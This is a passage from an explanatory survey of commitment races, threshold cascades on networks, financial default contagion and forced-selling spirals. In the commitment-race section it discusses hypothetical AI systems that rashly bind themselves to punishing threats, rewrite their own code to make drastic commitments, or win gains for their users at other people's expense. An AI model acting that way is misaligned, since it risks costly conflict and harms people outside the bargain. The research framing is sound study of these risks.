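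Xia and Conitzer also ran simulations, with 25,000 random sets of preferences for each setting. They compared the option that wins when people vote strategically in turn with the one that wins when everyone votes honestly. They tested the rule used above and a veto rule, under which each voter rejects one option and the option with the fewest rejections wins. On average, slightly more voters preferred the result of strategic voting in turn than preferred the result of honest voting.

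The theorem therefore supports only part of the claim about cascades. It shows that a few binding choices can lead a whole group to a result almost everyone dislikes, but not how often this happens, and the simulations give no reason to think it is typical. Every vote is also visible to everyone who votes later, so there are no network links along which responses could spread and no gain to measure.

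### The race to commit first

If the coin goes to whoever commits first, both Ann and Bob want to commit as early as they can. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) calls this a commitment race. The usual example is Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other driver then has to swerve. If both throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, they crash.

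The order of commitments depends on which agent learns of the other's commitment while still free to choose, not necessarily on which agent commits earlier in time. An agent that studies its rivals may learn that one of them is already committed, and then its best choice is to give way. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it has learned or thought much, although they would all be better off if they all thought before committing.

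Agents can end up in a fight even if they only want to protect themselves. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each bind themselves to punish bullying, but have slightly different ideas of what counts as a reasonable demand. Suppose A and B have to divide 100 hours of computer time, and B can use at most 50. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of their shares, which gives them 50 hours each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could use, which is 66⅔ hours for A and 33⅓ for B. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, each will see the other's demand as bullying and punish it.

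Kokotajlo argues that the pressure to commit applies early, when an agent may not yet be capable enough to foresee this problem and choose a better commitment. *Open-minded updatelessness*, a 2023 post, raises a similar worry about agents that bind themselves to whatever policy looked best before they learned more. It warns that early AI systems might rush into this and be unable to deal properly with possibilities they hadn't thought of.

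Another objection is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats, so AI systems may not either. Reputation is part of what holds people back, since a child who hands over lunch money will probably face the same bully tomorrow. Kokotajlo suspects that reputation may restrain AI systems less. They could make drastic commitments by changing their own code, and some might be harder to retaliate against. Commercial pressure could also encourage commitments. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a possible arms race in which assistants that can commit more credibly get better results for their users, potentially at other people's expense.

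An agent can discourage greedy demands by accepting them only some of the time. Suppose two agents must agree on how to split $10 or get nothing, and one demands $6. If the other accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, the demand is worth slightly less than $5 on average, which is worse than asking for an even split. Racing to commit to such a demand is therefore pointless against an agent known to respond this way. But if the greedy agent committed before learning how the other responds, both still get nothing slightly more than one time in six.

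*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, argued that an agent could avoid being pushed around by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposal might stop a small overlap between two demands from turning into a disaster.

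Kokotajlo wasn't certain that commitment races would be a big problem, and other researchers are undecided about how much to worry. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni expects smart agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, but thinks several of the usual arguments for this are overconfident.

Agents may also be able to make a clash less costly without settling who would have won it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, study joint commitments that leave nobody worse off, however the agents would have played. One of their examples is a version of Chicken. Ann's payoff comes first in each pair:

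| | Without the agreement | With the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither swerves** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| **Only Bob swerves** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| **Only Ann swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Bob can also concede, which gives Ann 8 and Bob 0. He would never choose this on his own, because swerving always gives him more. Under the agreement, Ann and Bob each write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and these choices determine what they do. If Ann writes "dare" and Bob writes "swerve", Bob concedes and Ann gives him 3 of her 8 points. If both write "dare", a lottery gives them a 5 in 12 chance of crashing, and otherwise they both swerve.

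Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the game is strategically unchanged. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore assume that both players will write down what they would have done anyway. Ann and Bob can sign the agreement even if each is sure that the other would have swerved. In tests on randomly generated games, allowing payments between players made such agreements possible much more often than earlier methods did.

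The agreement doesn't end the race to commit first, because Ann still does best if she commits to writing "dare" before Bob does. It reduces the average loss from a clash from 9 points each to 2, but it works only if both sign before either has made a commitment that rules it out.

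## Commitments that fire when enough neighbours act

Agents in a commitment race have to work out what the others might commit to, but many commitments only require an agent to count how many others have acted. A worker might promise to strike if 60 colleagues do, or a firm might promise to suspend deliveries once a fifth of its suppliers have. Threshold models show what happens when many agents follow rules like these. The models don't depend on why an agent follows its rule, so they cover people who have bound themselves as well as people who just feel safer acting once enough others have.

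### A crowd of 100 people

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. One person will riot whatever the others do. Another will riot if one other person does, a third if two others do, and so on up to someone who will join only if all 99 others have. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second. Those two bring in the third, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

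If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the instigator still breaks a window, but the riot ends there because nobody else is willing to join a single rioter. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter points out that newspapers would probably report the first event as the work of a radical crowd and the second as one troublemaker among solid citizens.

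In any crowd, if a share *r* is rioting now, the share rioting at the next step will be *F*(*r*), where *F*(*x*) is the share of people whose thresholds are no higher than *x*. The riot stops growing when *F*(*r*) equals *r*. Granovetter applied this rule to 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As he increased the standard deviation, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about 6, then jumped to nearly 100 when the standard deviation reached about 12.2.

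Chance can therefore matter more than a city's overall mix of thresholds. Suppose 1% of a city's people have each threshold from 0 to 99, and crowds of 100 form at random. About 37% of crowds will contain nobody with a threshold of 0, so nobody riots. Roughly another 14% will contain exactly one person with a threshold of 0 and nobody with a threshold of 1, so that person riots alone. About half of all crowds will therefore have at most one rioter, even though the city has the same mix of thresholds as the crowd in which everyone riots.

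Everyone in these crowds watches everyone else. When Granovetter gave friends more influence than strangers in his simulations, the most common result for the crowd that had produced 100 rioters was a single rioter. The number of rioters therefore depends on who pays attention to whom, as well as on the thresholds.

### When one node can start a large cascade

Watts put the thresholds on a random network, where each node sees only its neighbours and acts once a certain share of them have acted. He asked when a single active node could set off a global cascade, one that spreads to a sizeable share of even an infinitely large network.

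Early in a cascade, hardly any node has more than one active neighbour, so the cascade can spread only through vulnerable nodes, which one neighbour can tip. Let *p*ₖ be the share of nodes with *k* links, *r*ₖ the share of those that are vulnerable, and *z* the average number of links. Now follow a link out from an active node:

1. The node at the other end has *k* links with probability *kp*ₖ/*z*. A node with ten links is ten times as likely to be there as a node with one.
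2. That node responds with probability *r*ₖ.
3. If it responds, it has *k* − 1 other links along which the cascade can continue, because one link leads back to where the cascade came from.

Multiplying these together and adding up over every value of *k* gives the gain:

gain = (1/*z*) × Σ *k*(*k* − 1)*p*ₖ*r*ₖ

A global cascade is possible if the gain is above 1, that is, if the sum exceeds *z*. The formula counts links, but the number of newly active nodes grows at the same rate. Watts found this condition by working out when clusters of vulnerable nodes join into one that spans the network. *Dynamical Systems on Networks* (2014) derives the same condition by determining whether a tiny disturbance grows from one step to the next.

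Suppose every node has a threshold of 0.18. One active neighbour out of five is 20%, which is enough, but one out of six is only 16.7%. So nodes with up to five links are vulnerable and the rest are not. If every pair of nodes is equally likely to have a link, the number of links per node follows a Poisson distribution, and the sum works out like this:

| Links, *k* | *k*(*k* − 1) | Share of nodes, *z* = 4 | Adds to sum | Share of nodes, *z* = 6 | Adds to sum |
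|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 14.7% | 0.29 | 4.5% | 0.09 |
| 3 | 6 | 19.5% | 1.17 | 8.9% | 0.54 |
| 4 | 12 | 19.5% | 2.34 | 13.4% | 1.61 |
| 5 | 20 | 15.6% | 3.13 | 16.1% | 3.21 |
| **Sum** | | | **6.94** | | **5.44** |

(The columns are slightly off because of rounding.) Nodes with fewer than two links add nothing because they can't pass the cascade on. Dividing each sum by *z* gives a gain of 1.73 for the network with an average of four links and 0.91 for the network with an average of six. One node can therefore start a global cascade in the first network but not in the second.

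### Why more links first help and then hinder

With the same threshold, the gain is just under 1 when nodes average one link each. It rises to 1.94 at three links, then falls below 1 again at about 5.76.

In a very sparse network, nearly every node would respond to a single neighbour, but the network is in fragments, so a cascade soon runs out of nodes to reach. Extra links join the fragments but also make each node harder for a single neighbour to tip. With an average of six links per node, about 45% of nodes would still respond to a single neighbour, but these have the fewest links, so they spread the cascade poorly.

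Diseases spread differently because healthy contacts don't cancel out an infected one. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) compares infections with threshold cascades on networks where every node has about the same number of links, *z*. An infection spreads widely if its transmission rate is above 1/*z*, while a threshold cascade needs a threshold below 1/*z*. Extra links therefore make it easier for an infection to spread widely but harder for a cascade to occur.

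Near the upper limit, global cascades are rare but very large. Most shocks die out at once because they reach only nodes that a single active neighbour can't tip. Occasionally a shock reaches the remaining large cluster of vulnerable nodes and spreads through it. Many other nodes then have several active neighbours, so they respond too, and the dense links carry the cascade to almost every node. Watts ran 1,000 trials on networks of 1,000 nodes with an average of 6.14 links per node, slightly above the limit for an infinite network. One cascade spread through the whole network, and the rest stayed small.

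Someone watching such a network could see hundreds of shocks fade and reasonably conclude it was safe. Near the lower limit, cascades come in a wide range of sizes, so medium-sized ones give some warning. Watts noted in 2002 that there was too little data on the sizes of real cascades to tell which pattern fits which system.

The two limits also differ in which nodes start global cascades. Near the lower limit, the best-connected nodes are much more likely than others to start one. Near the upper limit, all nodes have fairly similar numbers of links, and an ordinary node usually starts the cascade.

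Watts also found that varied thresholds make a network more prone to global cascades, while varied numbers of links make it less prone. A node with a low threshold can be vulnerable even if it has many links, but a node that is vulnerable only because it has few links can't spread a cascade to many others. A high average threshold therefore gives linked commitments little protection against a cascade if a few well-connected agents have promised to act as soon as one neighbour does.

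### How clusters block a cascade

Random networks contain few tight groups, but people and firms often deal with partners who also deal with each other. In *Contagion*, Morris (2000) worked out how such groups affect the spread of an action when everyone wants to match their neighbours.

Suppose each person uses one messaging app with everyone they know. The old app is worth 1 point for each neighbour who uses it, and the new one is worth 2. Switching makes sense once a third of a person's neighbours have switched. If people live on an endless square grid and talk only to the four people directly beside them, the new app can't spread from a small group to everyone. A person just outside a block of users has one neighbour in four using the app, which isn't enough. If people also talk to their four diagonal neighbours, someone next to a long edge of users has three neighbours in eight using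 it, which is enough, and the app can spread across the whole grid.

Morris's contagion threshold is the highest threshold at which an action can spread from a finite group to an infinite population. It is ¼ on the first grid, ⅜ on the second and ½ for people standing in a line. Morris proved that it is never above ½. The reason lies in the number of links between people who have switched and people who haven't. If everyone needs more than half of their neighbours to switch first, each new switch removes more of these links than it adds. A finite group starts with a finite number of them, so the switching must eventually stop.

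A cluster can block the new app if every member has more than two-thirds of their neighbours inside it. Even if everyone outside switches, fewer than a third of each member's neighbours will be using the new app. Morris proved that an action fails to reach everyone only when such a cluster blocks it.

The groups can be small. In a row of three-person offices, suppose each person deals with their two colleagues and with one person in each neighbouring office. If one whole office switches, everybody next door sees only one of their four contacts using the new app, and it spreads no further.

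When thresholds are too high for one neighbour to be enough, an action needs people whose contacts overlap, so that newcomers see several others acting. If it spreads too fast, it reaches people who have little to do with each other, and stalls. *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026) makes a related point about long-range ties, which speed up the spread of a disease but may be useless or even harmful to an action that needs several exposures. A cluster with few links across its edge is a good barrier, but it doesn't protect against a trigger inside it.

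### Agents that look ahead

The nodes so far respond only to what their neighbours have already done. *Network Threshold Games* (Langtry, Taylor and Zhang, 2024), a preliminary paper, shows that agents who start from inaction and keep reacting to each other's latest moves end up with the least action consistent with their thresholds. If they instead move in turn, know each other's thresholds and foresee how later agents will respond, they end up with the most action the thresholds allow, provided each of them benefits when others act.

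In Granovetter's second crowd, those two outcomes are 1 rioter and 100 rioters. A full riot would satisfy everyone's threshold, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter. Someone with a threshold of 2 would join if they could foresee that doing so would bring in everyone else.

Foresight can also stop an action from spreading. *Characterizing Strategic Cascades on Networks* (Martin, Schoenebeck and Wellman, 2013) studies agents who choose in turn between two options, Y and N, and can't change their choice later. Each agent gets a bonus for choosing the option it prefers, plus 1 point for each neighbour who makes the same choice.

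In the smallest example, three agents are all neighbours, the bonus is 1.1 points, and each agent has a 9% chance of preferring Y. A short-sighted first agent who prefers Y chooses it. A forward-looking one realises the other two probably prefer N. If it chooses N, both will follow and it will earn 2 points, whereas choosing Y would earn it only 1.36 on average. So the first agent chooses N whatever it prefers, and the others follow. Short-sighted agents would choose Y nearly 7% of the time, while forward-looking ones never do.

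The difference can be much larger when a scheduler sets the order in which agents choose, aiming to get as many as possible to choose Y. Martin and colleagues proved that the gap between short-sighted and forward-looking agents can then come arbitrarily close to 100 percentage points, in either direction, depending on the network and the payoffs.

In one network, the scheduler waits until three small groups happen to choose Y, then uses their choices to get a large central group to choose Y too. With short-sighted agents, this leads nearly all of them to choose Y. But forward-looking agents can expect most of the small groups to choose N, so none of them chooses Y.

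In the network with the opposite result, the scheduler publishes a conditional plan. If the first agent chooses Y, an agent who is sure to copy it will choose next. If the first agent chooses N, the order will be less favourable to it. Forward-looking agents then all choose Y, while short-sighted ones ignore the threat. The plan is itself a commitment. In a network of five agents, a scheduler who could commit to an order it wouldn't later want to follow raised the expected number of Y choices by more than half.

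Smarter agents are therefore not reliably safer. An agent's intelligence also doesn't help once the agent has handed its decision to a program that fires at a fixed threshold. The program responds like a short-sighted agent, so the agent can use foresight only when choosing the threshold.

### Cooperation that spreads and collapses

Thresholds can spread useful actions too. In an assurance contract, people promise to contribute to a shared project only if enough others promise as well. For example, ten households might each be asked to pledge $500 to repair a private road, with the pledges binding only if at least eight sign. No household has to pay before it knows that enough others have committed.

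Counting pledges instead of actions gets around the gap in the thresholds of Granovetter's second crowd. Suppose its members were workers with the same thresholds for going on strike. If they decided by watching each other, only one would walk out. If each signed a pledge to strike once enough others had signed, an organiser could add up the pledges and call all 100 out on strike. This method makes linked commitments more powerful, but it would also work for a riot.

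Ongoing cooperation is harder to sustain. In *Collaboration in Social Networks*, Dall'Asta, Marsili and Pin (2011) analysed a repeated game in which each player can contribute by giving up some points so that every neighbour gains 1 point. Contributors gain nothing from their own contribution, so nobody would contribute if the game were played only once. When the game is repeated, players can contribute on condition that certain neighbours keep contributing.

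The threat to stop has to be credible. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cal are all neighbours and contributing costs 0.6 points. If Cal stops, Ann and Bob each still get 0.4 points a round if they carry on, and nothing if they both stop. Cal knows this, so he stops contributing and collects 2 points a round from them. If contributing instead costs 1.5 points, Ann and Bob would each lose 0.5 points a round by carrying on without Cal. They would therefore stop if he did, so Cal keeps contributing and all three gain 0.5 points a round.

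Each contributor therefore relies on just enough neighbours to make contributing worthwhile: one if the cost is below 1 point, two if it is between 1 and 2, and three if it is between 2 and 3. When one of those neighbours stops, the contributor stops too.

At the lowest cost, contributors form pairs, and a defection affects only one other person. At the middle cost, they form loops, and a defection spreads around the loop. At the highest cost, contributors rely on one another across the network. Dall'Asta and colleagues found that, on a large random network where everyone has four neighbours, cooperation at this cost is possible only if at least about 80% of people contribute. A single defection is then likely to end all cooperation.

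Watts's formula helps to explain the difference. Every contributor is vulnerable to a single defection, so the gain is the number of neighbours each contributor relies on, minus 1. The gain is therefore 0 for pairs, 1 for loops and 2 when each contributor relies on three neighbours.

These mathematical results assume patient players who consider only the direct effects of a defection, so they don't show how often real cooperation collapses. They do show a conflict between credibility and resilience. When a player gives up 0.6 points to contribute, Ann and Bob are better off continuing after Cal defects, so his defection doesn't spread, but it also goes unpunished.

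### How far the assumptions hold

Real people don't have perfectly fixed thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, reran Granovetter's bell-curve crowds at the point where the result jumps, but let people sometimes act too early or fail to act, and let them stop after they had started. With fixed thresholds, about a quarter of the 100-person crowds ended with nearly everyone taking part, and the rest failed. When people made errors at an average rate of 3%, every crowd reached full participation within 25 steps.

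The errors made the outcome more predictable, because sooner or later someone acted early and restarted a stalled cascade. This happened even faster in groups of 1,000, while groups of 10 remained hard to predict. A gap in the thresholds, like the one that saved the second crowd, is therefore a weak safeguard in a large group. Software can apply a threshold more exactly than a person, but a bug or a false reading could still make it act early.

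The network may also change. In *Group dynamics shape contagion onsets and multistable active phases under collective reinforcement* (2026), people move between groups. Some movement helps an action spread, but when the action depends strongly on support from several group members, too much movement breaks up that support.

Watts's formula also assumes that the network is locally tree-like, meaning that a node's neighbours are rarely neighbours of each other. More clustering can make cascades larger or smaller, and *Cascades on a class of clustered random networks* (Hackett, Melnik and Gleeson, 2010) derives a test for which will happen. According to the review *Coevolution spreading in complex networks* (2019), clustering increases the average size of cascades when the average number of links per node is within a certain range, and reduces it outside that range.

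The simple theory sometimes works anyway. *The unreasonable effectiveness of tree-based theory for networks with clustering* (2010) compared its predictions with simulations on real networks. The theory accurately predicted the threshold at which large cascades stop for a Facebook network and a map of the internet, but not for the other networks.

The rule can also fail in finite networks. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) describes simulated cascades well inside the region where Watts's theory predicts none, because a cascade can spread from one cluster of vulnerable nodes to another. A gain below 1 therefore does not guarantee safety. The formula also applies only when a cascade starts from one node or a very small group. Several simultaneous triggers can tip nodes that would have withstood one, as the fire at firm D did in the line of five firms.

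Finally, nodes in Watts's model never switch back. This is realistic for a payment that nobody can reverse, but not for a strike or a halt in deliveries. If people can stop as well as start, Granovetter's full riot becomes fragile. When the person with a threshold of 1 goes home, the person who needed 99 others sees only 98 and leaves. The person who needed 98 leaves next, and so on until only the first rioter remains. Granovetter called this a "reverse bandwagon".

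Participation may never settle in a population whose members keep changing. *Oscillations in two-stage contagion on networks* (2026) studies how replacing old members with new ones can make participation rise and fall repeatedly.

Removing the original cause doesn't always undo a cascade. *Macro-level reinforcement tunes the transition order of reversible social contagion* (2026) models people who become more likely to adopt an action as it becomes more common. In this model, adoption can follow a different path when it falls than when it rises. Linked commitments can get stuck in a similar way. If two firms have each pledged to stay closed while the other is closed, both can remain closed after the problem that closed them is gone.

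## Unpaid debts that pass from firm to firm

The line of five firms stopped because each firm kept its pledge. A debt is also a commitment, but it does damage when a firm fails to pay it, because the creditor may have needed the money to pay its own debts. *Contagion in Financial Networks* (Gai and Kapadia, 2008) points out that a bank does not choose whether to default, unlike someone deciding whether to adopt a new technology.

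### Working out who can pay

When several firms owe each other money, what each can pay depends on what the others pay. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, showed how to work out all the payments together. Their model has three rules. No firm pays more than it has, creditors come before owners, and a firm that can't pay in full pays every creditor the same share of what it owes. Each firm's payment is therefore

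*p*ᵢ = the smaller of *d*ᵢ and *e*ᵢ + Σ *s*ⱼᵢ*p*ⱼ

where *d*ᵢ is the firm's total debt, *e*ᵢ is what it owns apart from other firms' debts, and *s*ⱼᵢ is the share of firm *j*'s debt that it holds. Eisenberg and Noe proved that some set of payments always satisfies this rule for every firm at once, and that under mild conditions there is only one.

Suppose A owes B $100, B owes C $100 and C owes D $100. Apart from these debts, A has $40, B has $20 and C has $10. Eisenberg and Noe's method, which *A Dynamic Default Contagion Model* (2019) calls the fictitious default algorithm, starts by assuming that nobody defaults:

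1. If everyone paid in full, B would have $120 and C would have $110, which is enough. A has only $40, so A defaults.
2. With $40 from A, B has $60 and defaults too. C would still be safe if B paid in full.
3. With $60 from B, C has $70 and defaults.
4. C pays D $70. D owes nothing, so there are no new defaults and the calculation ends.

The payments are $40, $60 and $70. The algorithm never has to take a firm off the list of defaulters, because a firm that can't pay in full when the others pay as much as possible can't do so when they pay less. If the debts run in a circle, the defaulters' payments depend on each other, and each round requires solving a set of simultaneous equations.

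Now suppose A had $100 until a fire destroyed $60 of it. B loses the $20 it would have kept, C loses its $10, and D is $30 short. These losses add up to the $60 the fire destroyed, so clearing the debts passes the loss along the chain without enlarging it.

### What default itself destroys

Real defaults usually also destroy value. *Financial Networks and Contagion* (Elliott, Golub and Jackson, 2012 draft, published in 2014) gives the example of an airline that can't pay for fuel, so its planes sit idle and it loses bookings, as happened to Spanair in February 2012. The paper cites an estimate that default costs an average of 21.7% of the market value of a firm's assets, though the figure varies a lot.

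Here is what happens to the chain if each firm that defaults loses part of everything it has, including what it has just received:

| Share lost in default | A pays | B pays | C pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40 | $60 | $70 |
| 21.7% | $31 | $40 | $39 |
| 50% | $20 | $20 | $15 |
| Everything | $0 | $0 | $0 |

When default destroys half, B and C still lose $20 and $10, but D now loses $85. The total loss is $115. The fire caused $60 of it and the three defaults caused $55.

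Gai and Kapadia use the assumption in the last row. They argue that it is realistic during a crisis, when nobody knows how much a failed bank will repay or how soon, and the people funding its creditors are likely to assume the worst.

Default costs also give creditors a reason to rescue a debtor. If D gives A $60 after the fire, everyone can pay in full. When default destroys nothing, D would spend $60 to recover $30, so it would lose money. Even if B and C contributed, the three together would only break even. When default destroys half, D would spend $60 to recover $85, so it gains from the rescue even without their help.

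Elliott and colleagues show that this can encourage a firm hoping for a rescue to make its own failure more costly and more likely, because doing so improves its bargaining position. Schelling's house buyer gained in much the same way by making one of his own options worse.

When default destroys part of a firm's assets, two firms can default solely because neither pays the other in full. Suppose two firms owe each other $100, and each also has $30. If both pay in full, both remain solvent. But if default destroys half of a firm's assets, both can also go bankrupt. If each receives only $30 from the other, it has $60, defaults, loses half and pays the other $30. Without default costs, this second outcome is impossible, because each firm could always pay $30 more than it received until both debts were settled.

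### How many borrowers a bank has

A lender can protect itself by making many small loans instead of a few large ones. Gai and Kapadia studied how this affects a whole banking system. In their model, banks lend to each other at random, each bank divides its lending equally among its borrowers, and then one bank fails. Contagion spreads too fast for the banks to change their loans.

A bank's capital is what it would have left after paying all its debts. In this model, a bank fails when one of its borrowers defaults if its capital is less than its total lending to other banks divided by its number of borrowers. For example, a bank with $4.5 million in capital that has lent $20 million equally among four banks loses $5 million when one defaults, so it fails. If it had lent the same total equally among five banks, it would lose $4 million and survive.

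This is Watts's threshold rule with capital divided by interbank lending as the threshold, here 22.5%. The gain is also similar:

gain = (1/*z*) × Σ *jkp*ⱼₖ*v*ⱼ

Here *p*ⱼₖ is the share of banks with *j* borrowers and *k* lenders, *v*ⱼ is the share of banks with *j* borrowers that one default can bring down, and *z* is the average number of borrowers. Watts's formula used *k* − 1 instead of *k*, but debts run one way, so a failed bank can pass losses to all *k* of its lenders.

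If every bank has the capital and lending in the example, and any two banks are equally likely to be linked, the gain is 1.73 when banks average four borrowers and 0.91 when they average six, the same as in the earlier example of Watts's model. As in that model, extra links can make large cascades rarer but bigger. A bank with ten borrowers loses $2 million from each default, so it survives two defaults but not three, and it may well face three once a cascade is under way.

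Gai and Kapadia therefore warned that a financial system's past resilience to large shocks was unlikely to be a reliable guide to the future. Their draft is dated March 2008, six months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed.

### How much firms depend on each other

In Gai and Kapadia's model, a firm with more borrowers lends less to each, because its total lending is fixed. Elliott and colleagues distinguish the number of partners a firm has, which they call diversification, from how much firms depend on each other overall, which they call integration. Firms in their model hold shares in each other instead of lending to each other, and a firm whose value falls below a set level suffers a further sudden loss.

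Suppose each firm is worth 1, *d* other firms split a share *c* of it equally, and it fails if its value drops by more than *m*. Elliott and colleagues proved that, in very large networks where firms have about the same number of partners, one ruined investment can bring down a sizeable fraction of all firms if *d* is between 1 and *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*, but not if *d* is below 1 or above *c*/*m*.

With a margin of 5% and half of each firm owned by other firms, these limits are 5 and 10. A large cascade can therefore happen with up to five partners per firm, but not with more than ten. With fewer than one partner on average, the network is too fragmented, as in Watts's model, and with many partners no firm depends enough on any other. In the draft's simulations of 100 firms, the number of failures also rises and then falls as firms have more partners.

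Integration also does the most harm at intermediate levels. If other firms hold only 4% of each firm, one failure hardly affects them. If they hold 96%, each firm's investments are so widely spread that the failure of its own business barely affects it. With a margin of 5%, a large cascade can't happen at either level, however many partners the firms have. But when a firm fails, greater integration spreads more of the cost to others.

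A firm may also depend heavily on another without knowing it. In one of Elliott and colleagues' examples, firm 2 directly owns 10% of firm 3, but it also owns 85% of firm 1, which owns 75% of firm 3. Through all direct and indirect holdings, firm 2's outside shareholders have a claim to 66% of firm 3's assets, most of which a check of direct holdings would miss.

### Why dense links absorb small shocks and spread large ones

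Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, returned to debts and asked how the best network depends on the size of the shock. The banks in their model are all the same size, and each owes other banks as much as they owe it. A bank must pay depositors, staff and taxes before it pays other banks. In the basic version, one bank suffers a loss, and a bank in trouble can't raise any money by selling its long-term investments.

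Suppose there are ten banks. Each normally earns $100 million and has to pay $95 million to depositors and others who come first, which leaves $5 million to spare. Each also owes other banks $100 million. The critical shock is the spare money in the whole system, or 10 × $5 million = $50 million. The table shows how many banks default after a smaller shock and a larger one:

| Shock to one bank | Ten banks in a ring | All ten linked | Two separate groups of five |
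|---|---|---|---|
| **$40 million** | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| **$60 million** | 10 | 10 | 5 |

After the $40 million shock, the bank uses its own $5 million and falls $35 million short. In a ring, where each bank owes everything to the next, one creditor takes the entire shortfall. It absorbs $5 million and passes on $30 million, the next passes on $25 million, and so on until seven banks have defaulted. If every bank has lent to every other, the nine creditors lose about $3.9 million each, which they can all afford.

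The ten banks together don't have enough to absorb the $60 million shock. When all ten are linked, the loss reaches every bank and all ten default. In the separate groups, only five default, because no links carry the loss to the other five. But since the surviving banks bear none of the loss, depositors and the others who should be paid first lose $35 million, compared with $10 million when all ten banks are linked.

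Acemoglu and colleagues proved this pattern for any number of banks, if the debts between them are large enough. For shocks below the critical size, the fully linked network is the safest and the ring is the most fragile. Above it, these two networks are both the most fragile, and a network with a weakly connected group is safer. If several banks suffer equal shocks, the critical size for each shock is the total spare money divided by the number of banks hit. Two shocks of $30 million can therefore exceed the critical size even when a single shock of $40 million would not.

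Acemoglu and colleagues use a measure called harmonic distance to explain why the ring and the fully linked network tie for last. A bank's harmonic distance is the average number of moves needed to get from it to the bank in trouble, when each move goes to a random debtor of the current bank and larger debts are more likely to be chosen. After a large shock, banks closer than a certain distance default. In the fully linked network of ten, every other bank is nine moves away. The furthest bank in the ring is also nine moves away, so a loss that reaches every bank in one network also reaches every bank in the other.

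The sudden switch depends partly on the assumption that banks can't raise money by selling investments early. When they can sell part of an investment early, the fully linked network is still safer than the ring for a middle range of shocks, but may be less safe than separate groups. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that increasing all debts between banks by the same factor makes the system more fragile, whatever the network looks like.

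### How much loss debts have spread in practice

Economists have used records from real banking systems to estimate how far one bank's failure would spread. *Interbank Exposures* (Furfine, 2003) used data on short-term loans between US banks and found the risk of contagion to be economically small. *Estimating Bilateral Exposures in the German Interbank Market* (Upper and Worms, 2004) had to estimate from balance sheets which banks had lent to which, and found that a single failure could bring down banks with up to 15% of the system's assets. Both results come from simulated failures.

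People who think direct contagion is small usually argue that banks fail together mostly because they have made similar investments. Elsinger, Lehar and Summer (2006), in *Risk Assessment for Banking Systems*, studied all the banks in Austria and found that similar investments were a bigger source of danger than debts between banks. Edward Lazear, who chaired the US President's Council of Economic Advisers during the 2007–08 crisis, similarly believed that the fall of Lehman Brothers was more a result of weaknesses in the economy than the cause of the crisis.

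But the Austrian study also found that contagion, though rare, could wipe out a major part of the banking system, as one would expect from Gai and Kapadia's model. Governments also step in before defaults can spread. Elliott and colleagues mention the US rescues of the insurer AIG and the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The actual defaults therefore probably understate the damage that unpaid debts could have caused.

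Some low estimates may also depend on the model's assumptions. Glasserman and Young derived a limit on the probability of contagion that holds for any pattern of debts. Acemoglu and colleagues object that the model leaves out depositors and other outside creditors who are paid first. They argue that this omission in effect caps the size of the shock and so limits how far it can spread.

Another reply is that most of the damage spreads in other ways. A failing bank's creditors may stop lending to healthy banks, or a rush to sell may push down the price of investments that everyone holds. An estimate that counts only unpaid loans misses both effects. It will also be too low if it ignores default costs, which nearly doubled the total loss in the chain from A to D.

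The risks from similar investments and direct debts can also make each other worse. *Held-to-Maturity Accounting* (2026) applies the clearing model, with only partial recovery after default, to losses that banks' accounts don't show. A bank that plans to hold a bond until it is repaid can keep recording it at roughly the purchase price, even if the market price has fallen. When interest rates rise, many banks have such losses at once. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a smaller shock to a bank is then enough to make its debts spread losses instead of absorbing them.

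## Automatic selling and falling prices

Two banks that have never dealt with each other can still hurt each other if they own the same bonds. When one sells in a hurry, the price falls and the other's bonds are worth less. A fall in an asset's price affects everyone who owns it and can trigger sales they arranged long before.

A stop-loss order tells a broker to sell if the price drops to a set level, and the investor can usually cancel it before then. People who trade with borrowed money have less freedom. They must leave some of their own money with the broker as margin against losses. If the price falls, the broker demands more money, known as a margin call, and may sell the investment if it doesn't arrive. On a cryptocurrency exchange, software often closes the position without asking, which is called liquidation.

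*Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives the example of a trader who puts up $1,000 to hold a $10,000 position. A 10% fall would wipe out the $1,000, so the exchange closes the position after a 9% fall, when $100 is left. If the price drops 12% before the exchange can sell, the loss is $1,200 and someone else has to cover the remaining $200.

### How a fall feeds itself

Suppose bad news lowers a price by *x*%, and each 1% fall causes forced sales that lower the price by a further *g*%. The gain, *g*, now counts percentage points of the starting price instead of failed firms, but the rounds add up as before. If *g* is below 1, the total fall is

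*x* + *gx* + *g*²*x* + … = *x*/(1 − *g*)

Here is what happens after a 2% fall:

| | *g* = 0.6 | *g* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| **News** | 2.00% | 2.00% |
| **First forced sales** | 1.20% | 1.80% |
| **Second** | 0.72% | 1.62% |
| **Third** | 0.43% | 1.46% |
| **All later rounds** | 0.65% | 13.12% |
| **Total fall** | **5%** | **20%** |

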